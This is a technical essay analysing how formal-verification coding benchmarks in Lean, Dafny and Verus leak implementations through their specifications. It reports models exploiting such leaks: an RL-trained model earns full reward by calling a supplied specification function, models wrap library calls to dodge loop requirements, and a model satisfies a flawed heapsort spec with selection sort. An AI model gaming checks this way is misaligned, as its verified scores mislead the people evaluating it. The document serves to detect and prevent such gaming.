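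The original double arrow contained both directions. Rewriting it as implications meant stating each direction separately, and the authors stated one of them twice and left out the other. Adding the missing line repairs the specification:

```lean
(List.Palindrome q → List.sum q ≤ w → result)
```

However, the repaired specification is logically equivalent to the leaking one. Any complete specification of a task with a yes-or-no answer must determine when the answer is yes, so it is equivalent to `result ↔ C` for some condition C, even if it is written as separate implications. The model can still copy C if Lean can run it.

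Lean can run `List.Palindrome` here even though it is an inductive relation, the same kind of definition that CLEVER uses for Fibonacci, because Lean's mathematical library includes a procedure that decides it by comparing the list with its reverse. GPT-4o's copied program depended on that procedure. The same program satisfies the version of the specification with implications, and after simplification the proof needs only propositional logic.

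GPT-4o did not copy in its second attempt. It compared the list with its reverse, checked the sum, and then failed to complete the proof. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the non-computable version forced the model to reason. The example shows only one attempt at each version, so the difference may be due to chance. The proof may also have failed simply because the model had to connect its own description of palindromes to `List.Palindrome`, a step it would have avoided by copying.

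There is little other evidence about how much the style deters copying, since nobody seems to have run a model on the same problems in both styles. CLEVER's low scores don't settle the question, because models can evidently do badly even on a benchmark that leaks. The best system in the original CLEVER tests proved 14 of 161 implementations correct, but *WybeCoder* cites a proof success rate of only 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 on VERINA, where it considers leakage common. The correctness proofs that models completed on CLEVER ranged from 3 to 35 lines, and a three-line proof suggests either a very easy task or a specification close to the code.

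### Evaluating arithmetic expressions

Problem 160 was harder to specify. The task is to evaluate an arithmetic expression such as 2 + 3 × 4 − 5. Python's built-in function `eval` can do this from the text, but Lean has no counterpart, so Thakur and colleagues had to define what the value of an expression is.

The computable version is an ordinary evaluator. It converts the strings into numbers and operators, then makes one pass for multiplication and division and another for addition and subtraction. In the example, the first pass gives 2 + 12 − 5 and the second gives 9. A specification that required the result to equal the evaluator's output would give the model the entire program.

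The non-computable version replaces the evaluator with three relations between a list of strings and a number, one built on top of another. The top one reads, with some type declarations omitted:

```lean
inductive evalArith_add : List String → Int → Prop
  | of_mul (h : evalArith_mul ts r) : evalArith_add ts r
  | step (h1 : evalArith_add ts1 r1) (h2 : evalArith_add ts2 r2)
      (hop : applyOp r1 r2 "+" = some r ∨ applyOp r1 r2 "-" = some r) :
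      evalArith_add (ts1 ++ "+" :: ts2) r
```

The rule `of_mul` passes on any value from the relation below. The rule `step` covers an expression containing a plus sign. If the part before the sign has value r1 and the part after it has value r2, the whole has value r, the result of applying an operator to r1 and r2. Unlike the Fibonacci rules, `step` is hard to transcribe into code, because an expression may contain several plus signs and the rule fits each of them, so it doesn't determine what a program should do next.

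But the rule as printed is wrong. The premise `hop` allows r to be either the sum or the difference, while the expression contains a plus sign in both cases. The relation therefore gives 2 + 3 both the value 5 and the value −1. The middle relation likewise lets a multiplication sign stand for division.

A different problem is that the lowest relation lets a proof split an expression at any operator, in any order, and the two relations above it accept whatever it produces. Splitting the example at the multiplication sign gives (2 + 3) × (4 − 5), which is −5. A program that ignores precedence and works from left to right gets 15, which the specification also accepts. The translation into relations dropped the evaluator's rule that multiplication comes first.

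A correct specification for arithmetic expressions could use two relations, with a separate rule for each sign. The first would cover products, which are built from single numbers with multiplication and division signs. The second would cover sums, where the part to the left of a plus or minus sign is a sum and the part to the right is a product. Only one way of splitting an expression would then fit the rules, and the model would still have to write the code that finds it.

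Sosso and colleagues report another fault in the released version of this problem. Its helper function gives no value for a division by zero, so no program can satisfy the specification on an expression that contains one.

The printed arithmetic relation, the Fibonacci specification with "or" and problem 72 all accept more than one output for an input that has a single right answer. An author can look for this fault by trying to prove that any two accepted outputs are equal:

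```lean
theorem unique_output (x : Input) (r₁ r₂ : Output) :
    post x r₁ → post x r₂ → r₁ = r₂
```

For `IsFib` the proof is a routine induction. For problem 72 it fails at once, because the specification accepts both true and false for the list containing 3. Attempting this proof would have exposed all three of these errors before any model was tested on the benchmark. The check does not suit tasks with many correct answers, such as problem 32, which asks for an approximate root of a polynomial. It also cannot detect a specification that determines a unique but wrong answer.

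### What the style costs

Thakur and colleagues report that writing a specification took 25 minutes on average and that reviewing one another's work took another 15. Some of the complex non-computable specifications took over an hour. At 40 minutes each, a small team can manage 161 specifications, which take about 107 hours in total. The 12,504 specifications of the vericoding benchmark would take more than 8,000 hours at the same rate, or over four years of full-time work for one person.

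Checking that a specification is usable takes extra work. The team wrote correctness proofs of 10 to 225 lines for a small random sample of problems. One of the five separate worked examples in the prompts has a 309-line correctness proof.

Fifteen minutes of review evidently wasn't enough, since the audit found half of the references arguably erroneous. Sosso and colleagues trace 48 of the 80 faulty references to mistakes in encoding the task in Lean, such as a missing pair of parentheses or an "and" in place of an implication, and most of the rest to misreadings of the task. Not all of these errors come from the attempt to hide code, but a specification made of nested implications has more places for an encoding error than a single equation does, and is harder to review.

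For some functions, this style of specification helps little, however much effort goes into it. Thakur and colleagues left out HumanEval's MD5 problem, partly because any specification of a checksum has to describe the computation itself.

### Whether "non-computable" is the right criterion

A good specification can be computable. CLEVER's own specification for the largest element of a list is essentially the declarative postcondition of `largest`. Its conditions range over the positions in a finite list, so Lean can decide them for any given list and result. It is therefore computable under a literal reading of the definition, but it contains no program to copy.

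A non-computable specification can also leak, as `IsFib` does. The released specification for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is another case. It requires, for every i,

```lean
implementation (i + 1) - (implementation i) = i + 1
```

Lean cannot check this equation for infinitely many values of i, so the specification counts as non-computable. But moving one term across the equals sign gives the recursive program. The equation also refers to the program's own outputs, as does the Fibonacci specification that Thakur and colleagues present as leaking. Their labels don't always follow their definition. They call the array version of Fibonacci computable, although it asserts that a certain list exists and Lean cannot search all lists. They seem to have judged, correctly, that the specification describes a loop.

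Whether Lean can decide the specification matters most for yes-or-no tasks. If the answer must be true exactly when C holds, and Lean can decide C, a model can copy C as the program. Writing C as a `Prop` doesn't prevent this, because Lean automatically converts a decidable proposition to a Boolean. Thakur and colleagues use this conversion in their reference program for testing whether n is prime, which consists of the library's proposition `Nat.Prime n`.

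Problem 48, which is to check whether a string is a palindrome, leaks in this way. The released specification requires the result to be true exactly when the helper function `is_palindrome` returns true. That helper is one line of executable code that compares the string with its reverse, so a model can paste the line into its program and complete the proof with the simplifier. Thakur and colleagues rejected this form in problem 72. The audit doesn't list problem 48 among the faulty references because the specification states the task correctly.

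When the output is a number or a list, a decidable specification only allows a brute-force search, but some searches are easy to prove correct. Problem 59 asks for the largest prime factor of a composite number n. A program can count down from n − 1 and return the first prime that divides n. This is easy to prove correct because there are fewer than n candidates, the search order guarantees that the answer is the largest, and the library already has a theorem that every number above 1 has a prime factor.

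When Lean cannot run a specification, authors also lose the easiest way to discover that it accepts wrong answers, which is to evaluate it on correct and incorrect outputs, as Ye and colleagues do for VERINA. In problem 72 they lost this check without gaining anything. Both conditions are decidable, and a single test with the list containing 3, a limit of 5 and the answer false would have exposed the missing direction.

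An author who wants to prevent copying is therefore better off asking what a model could take from the specification than whether Lean can run it. Writing the specification declaratively is often enough, if the author also tests whether it can be copied and checks the rules of any inductive relation. For yes-or-no tasks, the author needs a condition that Lean has no ready procedure to decide and whose rules don't spell one out. CLEVER's bracket-matching problems suggest a way to do this. Their specifications use a relation named `balanced_paren_non_computable` instead of a Boolean function. A standard definition of balance has three rules: the empty string is balanced, a balanced string stays balanced inside a pair of brackets, and two balanced strings in a row are balanced. The last rule doesn't specify where one string ends and the next begins. Programs usually avoid having to find that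 point by counting open brackets, but the rules don't include a counter, so the model has to invent it and prove that it agrees with the rules.

The counter still isn't hard to find elsewhere in CLEVER. Three other problems, including one on splitting a string into groups of brackets, come with an executable helper that checks balance while counting open brackets. A model trained on the public files has therefore been trained on the program that the relation was meant to hide.

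## How to keep code out of specifications in Dafny and Verus

A Lean program can call any executable function that its specification uses, so CLEVER tries to avoid such functions in its specifications. In Dafny and Verus, a benchmark writer can instead mark the function as ghost code, and the tool then rejects any program that calls it. Bursuc and colleagues do this in the vericoding benchmark, but they claim only that it partly mitigates leakage. A model can still read a ghost function and rewrite its body as ordinary code.

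### Which functions a program can call

In Dafny, whether a program can call a function depends on how the function is declared, and the syntax changed between versions 3 and 4. According to the official FAQ entry *What is the difference between function, method, function method*, `function` declares an ordinary function in Dafny 4, and `ghost function` declares a ghost one. In Dafny 3, `function` declared a ghost function, and `function method` declared an ordinary one. A 2013 copy of Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference* gives the old rule that functions are ghost by default and non-ghost code cannot call them.

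A specification written for Dafny 3 can therefore lose its protection under Dafny 4 without anyone editing it, because running code can now call every plain `function` in the file. If a function's body contains something Dafny cannot compile, Dafny reports an error instead. Reviewers should also check for `function by method`. The FAQ classes it as a ghost function, but running code can call it because its author supplies a second, executable body.

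Verus has three kinds of function: `fn` for running code, `proof fn` for lemmas and `spec fn` for specifications. Running code cannot call a `spec fn`. Verus specifications can use `int`, which is unbounded, whereas running code uses Rust's fixed-width types, such as `u32`. Dafny's `int` is unbounded in both specifications and running code, which makes copying between them easier.

### One leaking function, called and retyped

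A model caught using a function from its specification appears in Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis. Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark. One task asks for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. With shorter names, and without the function's own precondition, it reads:

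```dafny
function FarmArea(a: int, b: int): int { a * b - a - b + 1 }

method farm(a: int, b: int) returns (area: int)
  requires ValidSides(a, b)
  ensures area == FarmArea(a, b)
  ensures area >= 0
```

The model's solution was one line, in these names `area := FarmArea(a, b);`, and it earned the full reward.

If the author had written `ghost function`, Dafny would have rejected that call, but the model could have written `area := a * b - a - b + 1;` instead. Dafny checks the first postcondition by replacing the function with its body, which matches the assigned expression. The second postcondition is no harder to prove than before, so in Dafny the ghost keyword makes the model copy one line but adds no proof work.

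The same copy fails in Verus. Suppose the task allows sides from 1 to 100:

```rust
spec fn remaining_area(a: int, b: int) -> int { a * b - a - b + 1 }

fn solve(a: u32, b: u32) -> (result: u32)
    requires 1 <= a <= 100, 1 <= b <= 100,
    ensures result as int == remaining_area(a as int, b as int),
{
    a * b - a - b + 1
}
```

Verus requires every intermediate value to fit its type. If either side is 1, a × b − a − b is −1, which a `u32` cannot hold, even though the final answer of 0 would fit. The model can avoid this by returning `(a - 1) * (b - 1)`, but it then has to show that this product equals the formula in the specification and stays within range. Verus does little automatic reasoning about products of two variables, so the model would probably have to state both facts as separate assertions. The extra work is small, but the model can no longer solve the task just by copying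 the formula.

Recursive ghost functions are just as easy to retype in Dafny:

```dafny
ghost function Sum(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else s[0] + Sum(s[1..])
}

method Total(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == Sum(s)
{
  if |s| == 0 { r := 0; }
  else { var t := Total(s[1..]); r := s[0] + t; }
}
```

`Sum` adds the first element to the sum of the rest, and `Total` does the same in executable code. When Dafny checks `Total`, it assumes that the recursive call meets `Total`'s postcondition, so `t` equals `Sum(s[1..])`. Unfolding `Sum` once completes the proof. A loop that adds the elements would need an invariant, so the copied definition is easier to verify than the program most people would write.

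If a ghost function's body cannot run, for example because it quantifies over infinitely many values, a model cannot simply retype it as the implementation. Writing a specification in Dafny or Verus is therefore much like writing one in Lean, because the body has to describe the answer without computing it.

### Bit-string addition

A specification can also contain a computable function and still not give away the program. Bursuc and colleagues wrote a set of tasks called BigNum, about arithmetic on numbers too large for machine integers, which cryptography needs. One task is to add two numbers given as lists of bits. In Dafny, with the variables renamed, it reads:

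```dafny
ghost function str2int(bits: seq<int>): int {
  if bits == [] then 0 else bits[0] + 2 * str2int(bits[1..])
}

method add(x: seq<int>, y: seq<int>) returns (sum: seq<int>)
  requires valid_bitstr(x) && valid_bitstr(y)
  ensures valid_bitstr(sum)
  ensures str2int(sum) == str2int(x) + str2int(y)
```

The predicate `valid_bitstr` holds when every element is 0 or 1. The lowest bit comes first, so `[1, 1]` stands for 3 and `[1, 0, 1]` stands for 5. Their sum, 8, is `[0, 0, 0, 1]`.

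The function `str2int` fully defines how to turn bits into a number. But the specification applies it to the result as well as to the inputs, so it specifies only the output's numeric value, and the program has to find bits with that value. The copying test stops at its first step because no equation has `sum` alone on one side.

The farm specification applied its function only to the inputs, so the function produced the answer. Authors can quickly check any computable helper by seeing whether it is applied to the output. If it is, it tests a proposed answer, which is usually safe unless the helper is easy to reverse.

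The usual method adds the bits one position at a time and carries. The specification does not include the carry, so to verify this method the model needs a more general statement, that the value of the output equals the two input values plus the incoming carry.

There is a way around this, because `str2int` is fairly easy to reverse. A program can convert both inputs to numbers, add the numbers and convert the sum back to bits. The Lean version of the task defines `str2int` with an ordinary `def`, so the model can call it and has to write only the reverse conversion:

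```lean
def toBits (n : Nat) : List Int :=
  if h : n = 0 then [] else ((n % 2 : Nat) : Int) :: toBits (n / 2)

def add (v1 v2 : List Int) : List Int :=
  toBits (str2int v1 + str2int v2)
```

The proof needs two facts, each proved by induction on n: `toBits` produces only zeros and ones, and `str2int (toBits n)` equals n. Neither fact concerns the two inputs, and the proof never uses the precondition that they are valid bit strings. The model has done some real work, but it used Lean's built-in arithmetic for the addition, which was the point of the task.

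The model can take the shortcut in Dafny too, even though `str2int` is a ghost function there. It can rewrite `str2int` as an ordinary function and prove by induction that the two agree. Compiled Dafny code has unbounded integers, so the conversion works for bit strings of any length.

The shortcut doesn't work in Verus. An executable copy of `str2int` would have to return a machine integer, which has at most 128 bits. The precondition doesn't limit the length of the inputs, so Verus would reject the conversion because it might overflow. The model could define its own type for large numbers, but it would then have to write addition for that type, which is the original task. The limited size of machine integers blocks the shortcut here, since the `spec` keyword only forces the model to retype a short function. If the task had limited inputs to 64 bits, the shortcut would have worked in Verus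 too.

The BigNum scores fit this analysis but are only weak evidence for it. Between them, the nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 48.4% of the 62 tasks in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus. Across the whole benchmark, Verus scores are well above Lean scores. But the reversal on BigNum comes from only eight tasks solved in Lean against three in Verus, and the 62 tasks are variations on only 13 functions. The Lean and Verus versions also differ in quality, because 49 of the Lean files contain unfinished definitions and some Verus translations deviate from the Dafny originals. The paper doesn't include a solution to the addition task, so it is unclear whether any model took the shortcut.

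### How Bursuc and colleagues built the vericoding benchmark

Of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications, 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues collected tasks from earlier verification benchmarks (including CLEVER and VERINA), from programming exercises and from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. They deleted any existing programs and proofs, and used a language model to translate specifications from one language to another. The target language's checker tested each translation, and the model used any error messages to try again.

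A second model then compared each translation with its source to catch translations that made a task trivial, for example by replacing a postcondition with `true`. People also inspected a random sample. After these checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments. When the team later inspected successful solutions, they judged about 15% of the specifications to be poor translations, in addition to those that were too weak.

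None of these checks tests for leakage. If a specification gives away the code, a faithful translation of it will too. Bursuc and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for specifications that repeat the algorithm, but they took many of their own specifications from such benchmarks. Translation can also make a leak worse, as when the ghost function `str2int` became callable in Lean.

The team's prompts forbid tricks that switch off the checker, such as `assume`, and a script searches the answers for them. The model also cannot edit the specification. But the prompts don't forbid models from calling or retyping a function from the specification, and the team did not make every such function ghost.

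Two Dafny tasks in the paper's appendix, which Bursuc and colleagues give as an example of near-duplicates, show the consequences. In both, the program must count the multiples of a number in a given range. Each task defines an ordinary function that computes the count, then requires the result to equal that function's value and to be non-negative. In task DA0600, the function itself guarantees a non-negative count, so a program that calls it satisfies both conditions and the model has nothing left to prove. In DA0043, the function has no such guarantee, so the model still has to prove a fact about division.

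DA0043 also contains a mistake that would carry over to any program copied from it. Its division helper rounds negative numbers down with a formula meant for languages like C, where division rounds towards zero. Dafny already rounds down when the divisor is positive, so the result is often one too low. For the number of multiples of 2 between −1 and 0, the specification requires the answer 2, but the correct answer is 1, because 0 is the only such multiple. The verifier therefore accepts a program that calls the specification's function and rejects one that counts correctly.

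### Why the success rates don't measure leakage

Bursuc and colleagues report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. The best single model reached 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

Success rates include copied solutions, and a leaking task counts as a failure if the model copies the program but cannot finish the proof. We therefore cannot infer a minimum or a useful maximum for leakage from these rates.

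Ranking the languages by success rate doesn't reveal leakage either. Lean has no ghost barrier, so copying should be easiest there, but its success rate is the lowest. Differences in proof automation and training data probably outweigh any effect of leakage. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models have seen more mathematics than program verification in Lean. They attribute the lower Verus rate partly to overflow and to the split between ghost and machine types. Their quality check flagged problems with ghost types in 177 of the 2,166 Verus tasks they kept.

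The team manually inspected five successful solutions for each language and source and found no cheating beyond what the automatic checks had caught. This doesn't give a reliable leakage rate, because the team expects models to use whatever the specification reveals and may not have counted a copied function as cheating.

Tan's training runs give the best evidence that models exploit leaks in this benchmark. The model's average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 means a verified solution and 0.1 means a program that compiles but does not verify. Tan then read the logged solutions to five of these tasks. Some specifications were so weak that a constant satisfied them, and others, like the farm task, contained a function or predicate that gave the answer. The training program checked for cheating by looking for altered conditions and disabled proofs, so it would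 not catch a call to a supplied function. Five tasks are too few to show how often the model exploited leaks or how much of the improvement came from them.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the experimental set for faithfulness to the problem, leakage and difficulty, and kept 1,149. A task could fail on any of the three grades, and the filter tolerated some leakage, so these counts don't show how many tasks leak. A new training run on the filtered tasks peaked at a held-out reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Removing leaks may have lowered the reward, but the filter also removed easy tasks, which would lower it anyway. Publishing the leakage grades separately would give a first estimate of how common leakage is, subject to the grading model's errors.

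### AlgoVeri: optimality without a recurrence

Zhao and colleagues kept algorithms out of AlgoVeri's specifications by having experts write each specification by hand, with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They took particular care with dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a problem from answers to smaller versions of it. Textbooks present such algorithms as recurrences. In the recurrence for the longest increasing subsequence, the longest subsequence ending at a position is one element longer than the longest one ending at an earlier position with a smaller value (or has length 1 if there is none). A specification built on this recurrence would contain the algorithm, and if it were marked as ghost, the model would only have to retype it as executable code.

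Zhao and colleagues avoid recursive definitions here and state what makes an answer the best one. In Dafny, condensed and with shorter names:

```dafny
ghost predicate valid(s: seq<int>, p: seq<int>) {
  (forall i :: 0 <= i < |p| ==> 0 <= p[i] < |s|) &&
  (forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |p| ==> p[i] < p[j] && s[p[i]] < s[p[j]])
}

method lis(s: seq<int>) returns (len: int)
  ensures forall p: seq<int> :: valid(s, p) ==> |p| <= len
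  ensures exists p: seq<int> :: valid(s, p) && |p| == len
```

The predicate checks that the positions in a list increase and lie within s, and that the values at those positions also increase. The two postconditions require that no valid list of positions is longer than the result and that some valid list has exactly that length.

A model could retype the predicate as running code, but that code would only check a list the program had already found. The postconditions range over the infinitely many sequences of integers, so Dafny could not compile them even without the ghost keyword. To write the standard algorithm, the model has to find the recurrence and prove that it gives the best length among all valid lists. If the specification had contained the recurrence, the model could have skipped that proof.

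The specification for maximum flow does use recursive ghost functions. The task is to find the largest amount that can pass through a network from one node to another when every connection has a limited capacity. The functions add up the flow into and out of a node to compute the value of a proposed flow. The postcondition requires that some valid flow has the returned value and that no valid flow has a higher one. As with `str2int`, the model can copy the code that evaluates an answer, but it still has to find the answer.

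A brute-force program that tries every set of positions could still satisfy the verifier. AlgoVeri's second check, a language-model judge, should reject such a program because it does not use the requested algorithm. The judge had the largest effect on GPT-5.3 Codex in Lean, where the verifier accepted solutions to 18 of the 77 problems and only nine passed the judge. The number of problems solved fell from 38 to 33 in Dafny and from 11 to nine in Verus. But the judge also rejects attempts to bypass the proof, so these figures don't show how many programs used brute force.

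This approach takes expert time, which helps explain why AlgoVeri has 77 problems and the vericoding benchmark has thousands. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the shared style can be unnatural in Lean and may make the Lean tasks harder. Nobody seems to have tested the same models on recursive versions of these specifications, so how much the style reduces copying is unknown. Models score lower on AlgoVeri than on the vericoding benchmark, but AlgoVeri's algorithms are also much harder.

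### LCB-Pro-Dafny: correct programs that run too slowly

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) turned 250 programming-competition problems into a Dafny benchmark called LCB-Pro-Dafny. Its agent, also called AxDafny, writes a program, reads Dafny's error messages and revises the program, with up to 20 attempts per task. The agent solved 56.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5, with one attempt per task, solved 11.6%. On the 50 hardest problems, the rates were 28% and 4%.

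The team drafted the specifications with a model's help and reviewed them by hand. A model judge flagged 14 of the 250 because they did not match the original problem. One of these allowed the same object to be selected twice, so the team added a condition that the selected objects must differ. They also tested for weak specifications by submitting programs that returned a constant or an empty output. None of these programs passed on the 234 tasks where the test applied.

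These are good checks against weakness, but a specification that contains the whole program would pass them all. Breen and colleagues don't describe a test for leakage or a rule that specifications must be declarative. Their acceptance rules forbid a model from changing the supplied functions but not from calling them. The method they print to introduce Dafny would fail the copying test. It adds the numbers from 0 to n in a loop, with the postcondition `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`. A model could assign that formula to `s` without writing the loop or its invariants. The method is an illustration, not part of the benchmark, so it isn't evidence of how many of the 250 tasks leak.

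In Verus, machine integers would again be a problem for this formula. If n is a `u32` between 65,536 and 92,681, the sum fits in a `u32`, but n × (n + 1) overflows before the division. A model would have to use a wider type or halve the even factor before multiplying.

Breen and colleagues also compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and four ran out of memory. Of the 52 for medium problems, six passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer, which suggests the specifications describe the tasks accurately.

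Models could be producing slow programs by turning specifications into brute-force searches, but Breen and colleagues offer two other explanations. The specifications don't limit running time, so the agent can choose whichever algorithm is easiest to verify, and Dafny's sets and maps are slow once compiled to Python. Comparing the slow programs with their specifications would show how many are copies. The time limit would stop a slow copy anyway, but a copied formula like the one for the farm's area runs instantly and would pass.

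## Restricting the implementation when the specification stays executable

Some tasks have no precise description other than the algorithm itself. HumanEval's problem 162 asks for the MD5 checksum of a text, a 128-bit number that programs use to detect changes in data. MD5 pads the text, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits and runs each block through 64 mixing steps. A maximum can be described by a property, such as "no element exceeds it", but an MD5 checksum is defined as the output of these steps. Thakur and colleagues concluded that a specification would have to describe the exact computation. They also found no popular Lean library of hash functions to build on, so they left the problem out of CLEVER.

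Turning the computable definition of MD5 into an inductive relation would have done little to prevent leakage. Each step of MD5 fully determines the next, so a model could transcribe the relation into code rule by rule. In Dafny, marking the definition as ghost code would only make the model retype it as executable code.

*WybeCoder* restricts the program instead of the specification. The specification may contain executable code, but the program must be imperative, meaning that it uses loops and variables that change. The code in VERINA's specifications is functional. It defines the answer as the value of an expression, such as a fold over a list, without changing any variables. A model therefore can no longer solve the task by pasting such an expression into its program.

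### Loops in Lean, and how models avoid writing them

Ordinary Lean programs are functional, so the team uses Velvet, the verifier for imperative programs built inside Lean. The example that opens the paper, lightly adapted here, adds up an array:

```lean
method sum (xs : Array Int) return (r : Int)
  ensures r = xs.sum
do
  let mut total := 0
  let mut k := 0
  while k < xs.size
    invariant total = (xs.take k).sum
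    decreasing xs.size - k
  do
    total := total + xs[k]!
    k := k + 1
  return total
```

The postcondition leaks an implementation because Lean can run the library function `xs.sum`. The loop computes the same sum one element at a time, and its invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the first `k` elements.

Velvet turns the method into several statements to prove. Some concern the invariant, and another is that the quantity after `decreasing` shrinks with every pass, so the loop terminates. An SMT solver tries to prove each statement, and the model uses Lean tactics to prove any that remain. For the primality test in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, automation proved 14 of 15 such statements.

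But Velvet does not require a model to write the loop. A Velvet method is a Lean term whose body can call any ordinary Lean function, so `return xs.sum` would also pass. The team calls this functional leakage, where a nominally imperative method only wraps a functional computation.

Functional leakage can occur even if the specification gives nothing away. VERINA's basic_33 asks for the smallest natural number missing from a sorted list. The postcondition requires that the result is not in the list and that every smaller number is. In one of the experiments in *WybeCoder*, a model's whole program amounted to this line:

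```lean
return s.foldl (fun c x => if x = c then c + 1 else c) 0
```

The fold starts with 0 as its candidate and adds one whenever the next element equals the candidate. For the list 0, 1, 2, 4 it returns 3. The specification contains none of this, so the model had to devise the method itself. The fold would be a good answer in the original VERINA, where the task is to write ordinary Lean code, and is a violation here only because the task now requires a loop.

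### What the rules allow

The team's prompt instructed the model that writes the program to use loops and explicit variable updates for any work whose running time grows with the input. The program may use functional style only for constant-time operations, such as arithmetic, comparisons and reading a single array element. It may not use `map`, `fold`, `filter` or a library sort for its main work, or hide a traversal in a recursive helper called from a thin wrapper.

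Invariants and ghost variables may use functional code because they connect the loop's changing variables to a functional specification. The invariant of `sum` does this with `take` and `sum`. The rules also let ghost code describe the computation but not carry it out.

These rules don't stop a model from copying a formula. The loop-free program that a model can copy from basic_43, for the sum of fourth powers, runs in constant time and so complies with every rule. A specification like the one for the farm's area, where the copied formula needs almost no proof, would leak as badly as before. The paper's claim that the restriction "also prevents specification leakage" is therefore too broad.

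The model can still take much of its solution from a specification that traverses a list. For example, if the postcondition is `r = xs.foldl f a`, the model can start a variable at `a` and update it on each pass by applying `f` to it and the next element. Its invariant can be that the variable equals the fold over the elements visited so far. The prompt gives this kind of invariant as an example of what is acceptable. The main fact left to prove is that folding over one more element means applying `f` once more.

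This closely resembles the transcription that the team objects to in CLEVER's Fibonacci relation. The copied program can no longer be proved correct with one word, but copying it still requires no new idea. A specification that lists every increasing subsequence helps less, because a model would need intricate loops to build the same list and would probably do better to look for another algorithm.

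MD5 is closer to the fold, since it is usually described as a loop over blocks. The restriction would let a benchmark include MD5 without giving the model a finished program, but most of the work would be in the proof. The team did not try this. Its translation of CLEVER keeps the original's 161 problems, which do not include MD5.

### The judge and the drop in scores

Lean's proof check can't enforce these rules, because `return xs.sum` and the loop satisfy the same postcondition, so the team uses a language model to judge whether each solution is properly imperative.

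The paper added this judge after early experiments showed a high degree of functional leakage. GPT-5 solved 75.1% of VERINA's 189 tasks without any safeguard and 51.9% with the judge, which corresponds to 142 and 98 tasks. Both runs used subgoal decomposition, a system that gives each statement Velvet generates to a separate agent and revises the program if an agent considers its statement unprovable. The paper describes the budget as "8-turn pass@64".

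The model had presumably copied from the specification in some of those 44 tasks, but in others it may have written its own functional program, as in basic_33, so 44 is not a count of leaking specifications. In other tasks, it may have written a proper loop under the new rules but failed to finish the proof, since a loop needs an invariant and a termination argument that a wrapped library call does not. The judge may also have rejected some programs that were in fact imperative.

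The true number of leaks could also be higher than 44. If GPT-5 copied a fold in the first run and rewrote it as a loop in the second, the task counts as solved in both runs and doesn't contribute to the drop. The team reports that frontier models consistently verify simple scans and folds over lists, so this may have happened often.

The comparison may not isolate the judge's effect either. The first run did not guard against wrapping, so the rules in the prompt may account for part of the drop. Prompt changes do affect scores. In a different setup, with a sequential agent and four attempts per task, successive prompt revisions raised GPT-5's result on VERINA from 53.4% to 58.7%. The team could measure leakage better by sorting the 142 solutions from the first run into copies of the specification, other functional programs and genuine loops, which would require no new runs if the files were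 kept.

Nobody seems to have measured the judge's error rate. The team says it manually reviewed the programs and found them properly imperative, but it doesn't say how many it read. Reviewing accepted programs can reveal wrappers that the judge missed, but not loops that it wrongly rejected. To estimate both kinds of error, people would have to label a random sample of accepted and rejected programs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

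Missed wrappers matter more when a model gets many attempts. In the team's best result on VERINA, Claude Opus 4.5 had 16 independent runs at each task. Suppose all 16 runs produced a wrapper with a valid proof, and the judge missed one wrapper in 20. If its errors were independent, it would miss at least one of the 16 wrappers 56% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge is likely to give similar programs the same verdict.

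A person could feasibly check that result by hand. According to the project page for *WybeCoder*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 140 of the 189 tasks, or 74.1%. Twelve of these were proofs that the specification is unsatisfiable, which leaves 128 programs to read.

Benchmark authors could also give the judge less to decide. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software repositories in Lean, applies fixed checks before running a model judge. One check keeps only the text the agent wrote in the designated gaps and restores everything else from the original, so the agent can't weaken a specification or redefine a helper. Another accepts only proofs that rest on approved axioms.

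A similar check could enforce most of the imperative rules. A script could list every function that the program calls outside its invariants and ghost code, and accept the program if all of them are on a list of constant-time operations. The script could inspect the bodies of helpers that the model wrote in the same way, and reject recursion. Only programs that call an unlisted function would go to the judge.

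### What the restriction costs

The restriction changes which skill the benchmark measures. VERINA requires a correct Lean program, which is normally written with folds and recursion. *WybeCoder* requires a loop and its invariants, which is closer to how most programmers write software.

The team translated VERINA's preconditions and postconditions mechanically and considers its results directly comparable with earlier ones. The specifications are comparable, but the tests differ in two ways. A functional program that VERINA accepts now fails, which should lower scores, and Velvet's solver does some of the proving that a model would otherwise have to do, which should raise them. Nobody has measured the net effect.

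The team says that results on Clever-Loom, its version of CLEVER, are not strictly comparable with results on the original. CLEVER states each specification as one large proposition, but SMT solvers do better with many small statements, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the specifications into preconditions and postconditions. The team then reviewed the output by hand and repaired the unsatisfiable specifications it found. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62.1% of Clever-Loom, while the best earlier system proved 8.7% of the original's implementations correct. The gap also reflects a newer model, a different verifier, a larger budget and the repaired specifications.

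A program can also obey the rules and still not be what the user asked for. The team asked for heapsort, a fast sorting method that arranges the elements in a tree-like heap and repeatedly removes the largest. They divided the task into three routines and wrote a specification for each. The specification for the routine that restores the heap omitted the requirement that elements outside the heap stay where they are. The model therefore couldn't rely on the sorted part of the array staying sorted, so it added a complete selection sort to the main routine and explained why in a comment.

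The resulting selection sort satisfied the overall specification, and Lean accepted the proof. Selection sort consists of loops and swaps, so a rule against functional code would not exclude it. But its running time grows with the square of the array's length, which defeats the purpose of heapsort. A person noticed the problem while reading the proof script. After the team added the missing condition, the model produced a proper heapsort and verified it.

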